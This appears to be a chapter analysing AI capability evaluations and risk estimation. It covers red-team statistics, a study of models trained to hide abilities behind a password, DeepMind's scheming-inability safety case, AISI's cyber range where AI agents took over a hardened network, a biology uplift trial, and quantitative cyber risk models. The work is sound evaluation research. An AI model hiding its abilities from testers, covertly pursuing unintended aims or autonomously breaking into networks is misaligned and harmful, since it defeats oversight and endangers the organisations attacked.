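Long attacks are expensive to test from start to finish, so testers often divide them into stages and start the model from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-stage attack and a model that has failed ten times at each stage. From those failures, it calculates how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole attack rises above 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps all progress.

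The numbers differ so much because an attacker who must start again after any failure needs four successes in a row. If the model passes each stage about 9% of the time, which is still consistent with the record, it gets through all four without a failure only about 6 times in 100,000. An attacker who keeps each completed stage needs only four successes in total, in any number of tries. A gang that has stolen a password usually still has it when the next step fails, so an assessor of network attacks should lean towards the smaller number. Both figures also depend on the model doing no better in the real attack than it did from the prepared positions, which the test does not check.

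A negative result can still be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures its strength by how far it should shift the odds between a dangerous model and an acceptable one. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If a dangerous model would answer harmfully 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5% of the time, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nearly 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by less than a quarter. A negative result is therefore weak evidence when the harm is rare, unless the test is very large.

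Better testers can also learn more from each run. In an illustration from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. At the lower pair of rates, the simple prompt test would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. But Kaur invented the 90% to show the arithmetic. A real assessor has to find out how often the team's methods would work on a model that has the dangerous ability.

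### Testing the testers

Researchers can study what a failed test proves by giving testers a model that the researchers know has a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, reports such an experiment. The researchers trained language models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They used an established method for some models and a new method, which makes the ability harder to elicit, for others. They then tried to recover the ability with prompts, activation steering (which changes the model's internal signals as it runs) and fine-tuning.

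On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the more resistant models could do. Combining techniques seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

A team that had only prompts could have spent weeks on the programming task, gotten low scores, and wrongly reported that the model could not write the code. Outside evaluators risk the same mistake because they often can only send prompts to a closed model. They could ask the developer to fine-tune it for them, and should otherwise treat a failed test as weak evidence of inability.

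The experiment covers only two types of task, and the researchers deliberately hid the abilities, so it does not show how often ordinary models have abilities that prompts miss. Fine-tuning may also be worse at bringing out an ability nobody has seen than at restoring one the researchers hid themselves. But a developer could use the same design to check its own red team. It could train several copies of Larch to conceal a skill, mix them with copies that lack it, and count how many the team identifies. If the team found the skill in nine out of ten copies that had it, its failure to find it in the real Larch would be much stronger evidence that Larch lacks the skill.

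### When the testers can stop

Without a stopping rule, testers tend to stop when the release date arrives. It is better to stop when extra effort no longer raises the score, provided they have varied the kind of effort as well as the amount. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the hacking tests, which might have looked like a plateau to someone who kept rewording the prompt, but a different scaffold raised the score to 71%. Larch's developer could decide in advance to call the score flat only when a rebuilt scaffold and a round of fine-tuning each add less than two percentage points.

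The developer can then give the model to a second team and stop if that team finds nothing more. Two teams that use the same scaffold and have read the same papers will probably miss the same things, so the second team should choose its methods before it sees the first team's results. The second team also needs enough access. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release for its ability to automate AI research, with API access and some information from the company. METR thought full automation unlikely but said it was uncertain, and it refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information.

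Neither rule guarantees that the testers have found everything, so the developer also needs a safety margin between the measured score and the capability threshold. Suppose the threshold for Larch is success on half of a certain type of task, and with full effort it solves 12 out of a sample of 50, or 24%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 36%. If better tools added 12 points to the previous model's score in the months after its release, the developer should add those points to the 36% and plan for 48%, which is only 2 points below the threshold.

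Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such margins are dependable when they rest on precursor abilities, which are easier skills that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. The dangerous skill may follow the easier one before the next scheduled test, or a single improvement in training or elicitation may produce both at once. A developer can reduce the first risk by testing more often and making the margin larger than any jump it has seen between models, but this does little if both skills arrive together.

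When a model falls short of a threshold by too thin a margin, the developer can treat the model as though it had crossed it. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but it applies the corresponding protections anyway.

### Whether a failure can justify a release

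In a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations establish only lower bounds on what a system can do. Like Apollo Research, they see no principled way to tell how thorough the elicitation was. They conclude that developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure that a system is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart accepted that evaluations could, in principle, rule out misuse of an existing model. Evaluators would only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to fine-tune the model, but they lose these if the weights leak. In practice, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or under-elicited the models. They were less worried about sophisticated attackers as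 long as models did not far exceed human ability, because such attackers might find it easier to do the work themselves. This is less reassuring now that models can break into a well-defended test network unaided for a few hundred dollars.

Kaur argues that negative results can be useful even though no number of them can show that a model is incapable under every possible method of elicitation. A test can support a limited claim about a specified rate of harm, and the developer can calculate beforehand how large the test must be.

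Kaur's position seems more useful for a release decision, which rarely requires proof that no method will ever work. Larch's developer needs to know whether the gang with a month and $20,000 could succeed before the next assessment. If a more skilled team with a helpful-only model, fine-tuning and a larger budget has tried several approaches and failed, the developer has good reason to think the gang would fail too. The same evidence is much weaker for an open-weight model, because attackers have the evaluators' advantages and can take as long as they like. Such evidence also gives little reassurance about dangerous behaviour that nobody requests.

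Google DeepMind has nevertheless tried to show that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argues that such harm would require both stealth equal to that of the best humans and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity and noted that it avoids having to prove that the model's aims are good, which is harder.

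The argument only needs Gemini to lack one of the two abilities. The failed tests support the claim that it does, but not the claim that harm requires both abilities, which is based on published research and the company's own threat modelling. If one ability is enough to cause severe harm, Gemini could fail the tests for the other and still be dangerous.

### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with strong biology and hacking safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Under the definition Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, a model crosses this threshold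 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

The confidence limits for zero successes don't help much here, because the judgement depends on experts' ratings of how well people worked with the model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often made errors of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

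By Clymer's standard, the people in these exercises should be at least as capable as the team that the threshold describes. A well-resourced weapons programme would have far longer than 16 hours. Participants also reported problems with the product and its tools, which don't necessarily reflect the model's ability and which a determined team would fix. The tests therefore probably understate what a patient team could do with the model. Expert ratings can also vary widely. When chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

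Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, because the model is weak in judgement and originality, the abilities for which a weapons team would need a rare specialist. Anthropic also left some room for error with Mythos 5.1 by applying expanded safeguards even though it judged that model to be below the higher threshold. These safeguards restrict access to biology research that has both beneficial and harmful uses.

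Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the threshold, but doubts that this way of testing would give warning of a sudden jump. The scores rise a little with each model, and Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way to overcome the models' characteristic failures. Anthropic has also not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

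How serious this problem is depends on where the jump comes from. If a new model is suddenly much better, a thorough test of the finished model can catch the change before release. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could be early enough to prevent misuse, but not harm from a model the developer is already using internally. A jump could also come from users discovering a better way to work with a model that is already public, and the developer could not predict that from any pre-release score. Anthropic could look for such methods by letting one expert team keep working with Mythos for months after release. If the team found one, the company could tighten access, which the publisher of an equally capable open-weight model could not do.

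## Turning test results into an estimate of harm

To estimate harm from a test result, an assessor also needs facts that the test did not measure, such as who would attack and how often, what defences they would meet, and how much damage a successful attack would do. AISI's evaluation on Zero Energy produced a very clear result but did not establish most of these facts.

### The break-in at Zero Energy

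Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts of the network, for corporate business, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines monitors them for malicious activity. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

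Each model started on a machine that had standard hacking tools and was connected to the network, but it had no network account. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the built-in administrator in the research part of the network. Anyone with that hash can take control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
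|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, but its count excludes unfinished runs. If the model stalled in some of those, its true rate would be lower.

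At these prices, an attacker would hardly care whether the success rate was 78% or 100%, because the gang with $20,000 from the earlier example could pay for almost 120 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The testers' own token budget matters more. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of the successful runs, and AISI might have reported a much lower success rate.

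AISI also found that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A company can't protect itself from such an attacker just by closing the routes its testers know about.

### What the result leaves out

Three conditions of the test limit what an assessor can conclude about real companies. The first is that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The rate of twelve out of twelve therefore applies to an attacker who faces no safeguards, such as someone who has stolen the weights or who uses a future open-weight model of the same ability. A customer of the public service would have to get through hours of hacking without a refusal or an account ban, and the evaluation provides no estimate of how often that would work.

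The range also had no active defenders. It ran automated protection, but no security team watched the alerts or responded to the intrusion. Real organisations vary a lot in how actively they defend themselves. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that a human red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got into both organisations it tested in simulated attacks. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy resembles the government organisation much more than the water facility.

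Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would escape notice 45% of the time, and one that takes 42.6 hours only 11%. Both Astra models solved every completed run, but the newer one would succeed against this team about four times as often. The 5% is invented, and a model that knew people were watching might work more quietly. But some evidence suggests that stealth has not kept pace with other skills. In Irregular's tests on short individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

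The models also had more access at the start than AISI intended. They should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal and directly reach protected services, including the servers that control logins. The result therefore fits an attacker who already has a foothold better than one who starts outside. If a gang gets a foothold in only one company in ten, a model that never fails after that point will still succeed against only a tenth of the companies the gang attacks.

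The combined effect of other differences is harder to estimate. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the attack easier. But the network was small and tidy, with no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI expects a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

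An assessor could defend the claim that, without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can usually take over a small, carefully configured Windows network within a day or so, for a few hundred dollars, if it can reach the internal services and nobody is watching. The assessor would need further evidence to drop any of those conditions.

### A trial with people in a laboratory

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That takes an uplift trial, in which researchers give the model to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together modelled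 the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that scientists employ to deliver genes.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. The 76 in the control group could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and other ordinary websites, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Nobody received laboratory instruction beyond safety training, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

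This design deals with several problems of a simple before-and-after comparison. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more talented people all end up in one group. The control group shows how much people can learn from the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the trial started, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

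The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

This result does not rule out that the models helped. The ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters and with models that multiply it by more than two and a half. At the upper end, the chance would rise from 6.6% to about 17%, so if 100 people with bad intentions tried these tasks, about 17 would finish instead of seven.

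The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the success rates seen in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Few organisations could run a laboratory trial that large for every model release.

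Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring partial progress. Participants with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

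Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the range that, under the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more successes. Still, the results suggest that the AI models helped modestly, and the interval makes a five-fold effect on such tasks unlikely. That would help a government decide whether novices using mid-2025 models were an emergency.

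The trial is much less reassuring about late-2026 models or more skilled users. Participants often struggled to get good answers, particularly in the DNA task, where the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. A trained biologist might have spotted the errors. People who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many novices before the first task.

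AISI's earlier uplift study found a larger effect, with 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the models and measures differ, but it makes sense that AI would help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. An assessor who has only a study of plan writing should not assume that the same multiple applies to laboratory work.

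### When a score measures something else

Leading models had outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks before the trial, but in it they gave novices little measurable help in completing the work. Psychologists and educators would call this a problem of validity, which is whether a test supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The benchmarks might be valid tests of whether a model can answer an expert's well-phrased question, but they are much less valid for predicting whether a beginner will know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer.

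Even an index that combines many benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Suppose an index gives equal weight to hacking puzzles and written questions about security. Larch scores 90% on the puzzles and 50% on the questions, while a rival model scores 50% and 90%, so both average 70%. An assessor who relied on the index would treat the two as equally dangerous, although Larch is much better at the puzzles, which are the part that resembles an attack. Separate scores would reveal that difference, but not differences in anything the index doesn't test, such as whether a model gives up when its first plan fails.

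Benchmarks can also become too easy or too familiar. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may simply be harder. To find out which, testers could ask skilled people to attempt both sets. If people find them equally difficult, the model's extra success on the older set probably comes from familiarity. The newer set is the better guide to attacks on flaws that nobody has written about yet, but the older set is still relevant to organisations that are slow to install updates.

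Some testers are trying to make their tests more like real targets. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the benchmark that the company used to test GPT-6 Astra on real phones, databases, hosted services and networks. These systems keep their normal defences, and Irregular does not tell the model where to look. Estimating harm from a success on this benchmark takes less extrapolation than from a success on a puzzle, but the test still leaves out the people who would defend the system and the business that an attack would harm.

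Results on short tasks can be especially misleading about a model's ability to carry out long attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Compounding errors may explain part of this gap, since a model that succeeds at 94% of steps will complete 50 in a row only about 5% of the time. Zero Energy also required original research, which short tasks may not test.

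### Building a quantitative risk model

The same arithmetic is the basis of quantitative risk models, which try to connect a model's abilities with an expected amount of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different type of cyberattack. They calculate the expected damage in a year from four factors:

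expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modeller first chooses a specific scenario. For Larch, the developer might choose criminal gangs that break into regional hospitals and lock their records for ransom. "Cyberattacks on healthcare" would be too vague, because it covers attackers as different as a teenager and a foreign intelligence service, and almost every estimate would have to be made separately for each.

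Next, the modeller divides the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The Larch scenario might have five steps, all of which have to succeed: getting into the network, gaining administrator access, spreading to other machines, finding and disabling the backups, and locking the records.

The modeller then estimates each factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Murray and colleagues based these estimates on threat intelligence and past cases, and asked an expert to review each model. Suppose 20 gangs each attack ten hospitals a year, each of the five steps in an attack works half the time, and a successful attack costs $4 million. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

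Experts then estimate how the factors would change if the gangs had an AI model with a particular test score. If they think Larch would raise the chance of success at each step from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of success rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| | Without Larch | With Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success at each step | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 3% | 33% |
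| Successful attacks per year | about 6 | about 66 |
| Expected annual damage | $25 million | $262 million |

Improvements that look moderate at each step increase the expected damage about tenfold. If Larch cannot help with disabling the backups, so that success at that step stays at 50%, overall success is 20% instead of 33%, and the expected damage falls by about $98 million. If Larch saves enough work for each gang to attack 20 hospitals a year, every figure for successful attacks and damage in the right-hand column doubles.

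Experts give ranges, so the last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a range of possible damage instead of a single number. If the experts think each step's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 100%, and the draws are independent, 90% of the simulated attacks will have an overall chance of success between 18% and 53%.

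Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available at the time already raised the total risk above the baseline in seven of their nine scenarios. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly increased their success or the damage they did. The researchers advise, with good reason, against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Steps that depend on each other

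Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is rarely true of hospitals, because one with a neglected network is likely to be weak at every step.

Suppose that with Larch each step works every time at half the hospitals and 60% of the time at the other half. The average for each step is still 80%, but the gangs now succeed in all attacks on the first half and about 8% on the second, or 54% overall instead of 33%. Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. If a noisy break-in alerts the defenders, success at the first step makes the later ones harder.

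A Bayesian network can include such connections. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain fact to the facts it influences, with probabilities attached. In the Larch example, "the hospital is well defended" would have an arrow to each of the five steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to combine different kinds of evidence about AI and cyberattacks, and illustrates the approach with phishing.

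The modeller can then update the network as evidence arrives. If a gang has completed the first two steps, the chance that it has picked a badly defended hospital rises from 50% to about 74%, and the chance that it will complete the other three steps is about 79%. If the modeller treated the steps as independent, that chance would be 51%. However, the network includes only the connections that the modeller thought to draw, and each additional arrow requires more probabilities to be estimated.

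The experts' errors can be connected too. An expert who overrates Larch at one step probably overrates it at the others for the same reason. In the simulation that gave each step a range of 60% to 100%, the overall chance of success lay between 18% and 53% because high draws at some steps offset low draws at others. If all five steps share the same error, the range widens to between 9% and 90%. A simulation that treats connected errors as independent will therefore produce a range that is far too narrow.

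### Relying on experts

Most of the numbers about AI's effect come from expert judgement, because nobody has enough data on attacks to measure them. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate the factors for one scenario, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The specialists differed widely in how confident they were. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about how likely a step was to succeed. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks in the questions became harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models.

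The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates for all nine scenarios. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on the chance of success at each step, but often predicted a smaller increase in the quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. They may share the same mistakes, so their agreement with one another isn't a reason to trust them. A human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values, but this is a much weaker test than having a group of experts produce their own estimates.

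An assessor could skip the steps, describe Larch to the experts and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts could then account for things that a fixed model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more gangs, or hospitals improving their defences after the first few incidents. But two experts who both answer "$200 million" may be imagining different attacks, whereas separate estimates for each factor show where they disagree. It seems sensible to ask for both kinds of estimate, and to treat a large gap between the direct answer and the calculated one as a sign that the model has left something out.

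### From a benchmark to an attack step

The link between the test and the attack step is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on two sets of tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how much an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would help an attacker. Neither set covers everything an attacker has to do. For instance, a model's ability to solve hacking puzzles is only loosely related to how well it writes a ransom demand or identifies which hospital is likely to pay.

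A benchmark also stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. Murray and colleagues could estimate the risk from a model that reliably completes every task in their two sets, but their method would assign the same risk to every better model. If Larch and its successor both score 100%, they get the same risk estimate, even if only the successor can take over a well-defended network.

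Harder tests such as cyber ranges can reduce this problem, but they cost more to run, which limits the number of trials, and each range represents only one kind of network. An assessor could use the Zero Energy results to raise the estimate for gaining administrator privileges on an unmonitored Windows network. The results would not justify raising the estimate for initial entry by the same amount, because the router error let the models bypass that step.

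Assessors can check the link by predicting something they can later observe. If the model predicts that Larch will raise the success rate of simulated attacks on watched networks from 5% to 30%, the developer can hire a red team to run such attacks with and without Larch. A success rate of 8% with Larch would show that the experts had inferred too much from the benchmark, and the developer could correct the estimate before anyone relied on it.

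### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Given these problems, most developers define capability thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal. Google's threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, depends on whether a model gives high-impact attacks "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Meta bases its thresholds more on outcomes, such as an automated attack on a hardened network or large-scale fraud.

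There is a serious case for qualitative thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because new flaws keep appearing and defenders keep fixing old ones. A number could be wrong within months, while the meaning of a description such as "hardened targets" can shift as defences improve. Developers can also check a qualitative threshold with the tests they already have. A dollar figure would require them to guess how many gangs exist, and might make a poor guess look like a measurement.

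Murray and colleagues reply that a threshold based only on ability does not measure risk, so a developer cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds, with the uncertainty stated, so that developers can see when they are getting close. Vague terms also leave room for convenient interpretations. A developer that decides whether uplift is "sufficient" has to judge harm anyway, and outsiders cannot examine that judgement unless the developer writes it down.

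Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on how one word is defined, as the Astra models show. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because Zero Energy followed many good security practices but lacked some protections that a fully hardened system would have. On this evidence, whether GPT-6 Astra crosses the threshold depends on how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI had taken a cautious view before release, saying that it could not rule out that the model was "Critical".

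A qualitative threshold currently seems better for deciding whether to add protection. It lets a developer act on one convincing test without first estimating how many criminals will use the model. The threshold should specify the kind of target, the defences in place, the attacker's budget and the success rate needed to meet it, so that two assessors with the same results would reach the same conclusion.

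Quantitative models are more useful for choosing between safeguards, because some of the worst guesses cancel out. Suppose one safeguard would cut Larch's success rate at spreading through a network from 80% to 40%, and another would prevent a tenth of all attacks. The first would halve the expected damage and the second would reduce it by a tenth, whether there are 20 gangs or 200, and whether an attack costs $4 million or $40 million. Once the developer has checked that the gangs would not respond by attacking more often or finding another way to spread, it can decide which safeguard to build first without knowing whether the annual damage would be $25 million or $250 million.

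## Comparing test results with reports of real attacks

For the Larch estimate, an assessor has to get the number of gangs and how often they attack from threat intelligence rather than tests. By late 2026, threat intelligence and test results looked very different. AISI had found models that could take over its hardened network by doing original research, while the NCSC was reporting attackers who used AI to find old, familiar weaknesses more quickly. An assessor should work out what each kind of evidence could show before deciding that one of them must be wrong.

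### Who can see what

A developer sees more of how people misuse its models than anyone else, because it holds the accounts, the requests and the answers. It can often tell what a customer was trying to do and how much of the work the model did. But it sees only its own service. If a gang writes its phishing emails with Larch and its malware with a rival's model, each developer sees only part of the operation. If the gang buys access from an illegal reseller, Larch's developer sees the reseller's account, where the gang's requests are mixed with those of other customers. A developer also rarely learns what people did with an answer. And it decides which cases to publish.

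OpenAI publishes reports on influence campaigns and has banned accounts tied to Russian and Iranian operations. If it found a group using ChatGPT to write hundreds of articles for a fake local news site, it could see the group producing the articles but would have to look outside its own service to find out whether anyone read them. The campaign's success may also depend on how real the site looks, which a laboratory test of persuasive writing would not measure.

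Nobody sees all the use of open-weight models, because attackers can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a log or can close an account.

Security firms see attacks from the victim's side. Sophos (2026), for instance, describes a group that used AI agents to keep reworking its methods of evading victims' security software. The firm found that AI was speeding up familiar operations, but it had only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. Such firms see mainly their own customers' networks, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. Their investigators may also be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware unless the attackers leave their tools behind.

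Government agencies can combine all of this with secret evidence. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of the threat up to 2028, comes from a team that uses classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Readers cannot check the classified intelligence, but they can check the forecasts later because the NCSC ties its wording to a fixed scale of probabilities, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%.

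Breach statistics count harm more systematically than any of these, but they usually include little about how the attackers got in. Incident reports can explain a single case in detail, but they exist only if someone notices the incident and chooses or is required to write it up.

### What Britain reported in autumn 2026

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited an internet-facing application or a remote service, sent a phishing message, or misused a valid account.

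In the review, the NCSC also said it was highly likely that by 2028 someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, says that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. In the speech that The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) previewed, he attributed the expected rise to old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, not to new methods of attack.

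Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent frameworks, software that security professionals had built for testing defences. They ran these on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, had reportedly been used in a break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

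The NCSC found that these frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

"A marked rise" supports raising the estimated number of attacks per gang, particularly for organisations with poor basic security, but gives much less reason to raise the estimated chance of breaking into a well-run network. An assessor cannot enter the phrase directly into a risk model because it doesn't give a number.

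On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not visibly risen to match. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. These statements and the November finding may not refer to exactly the same thing, since an attack can use AI without using a newly discovered flaw. Still, the rise may have been under way for as long as twelve weeks before the NCSC announced it. The annual review's figures stop at the end of August, so they do not cover the autumn's attacks.

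### Japan's breach figures

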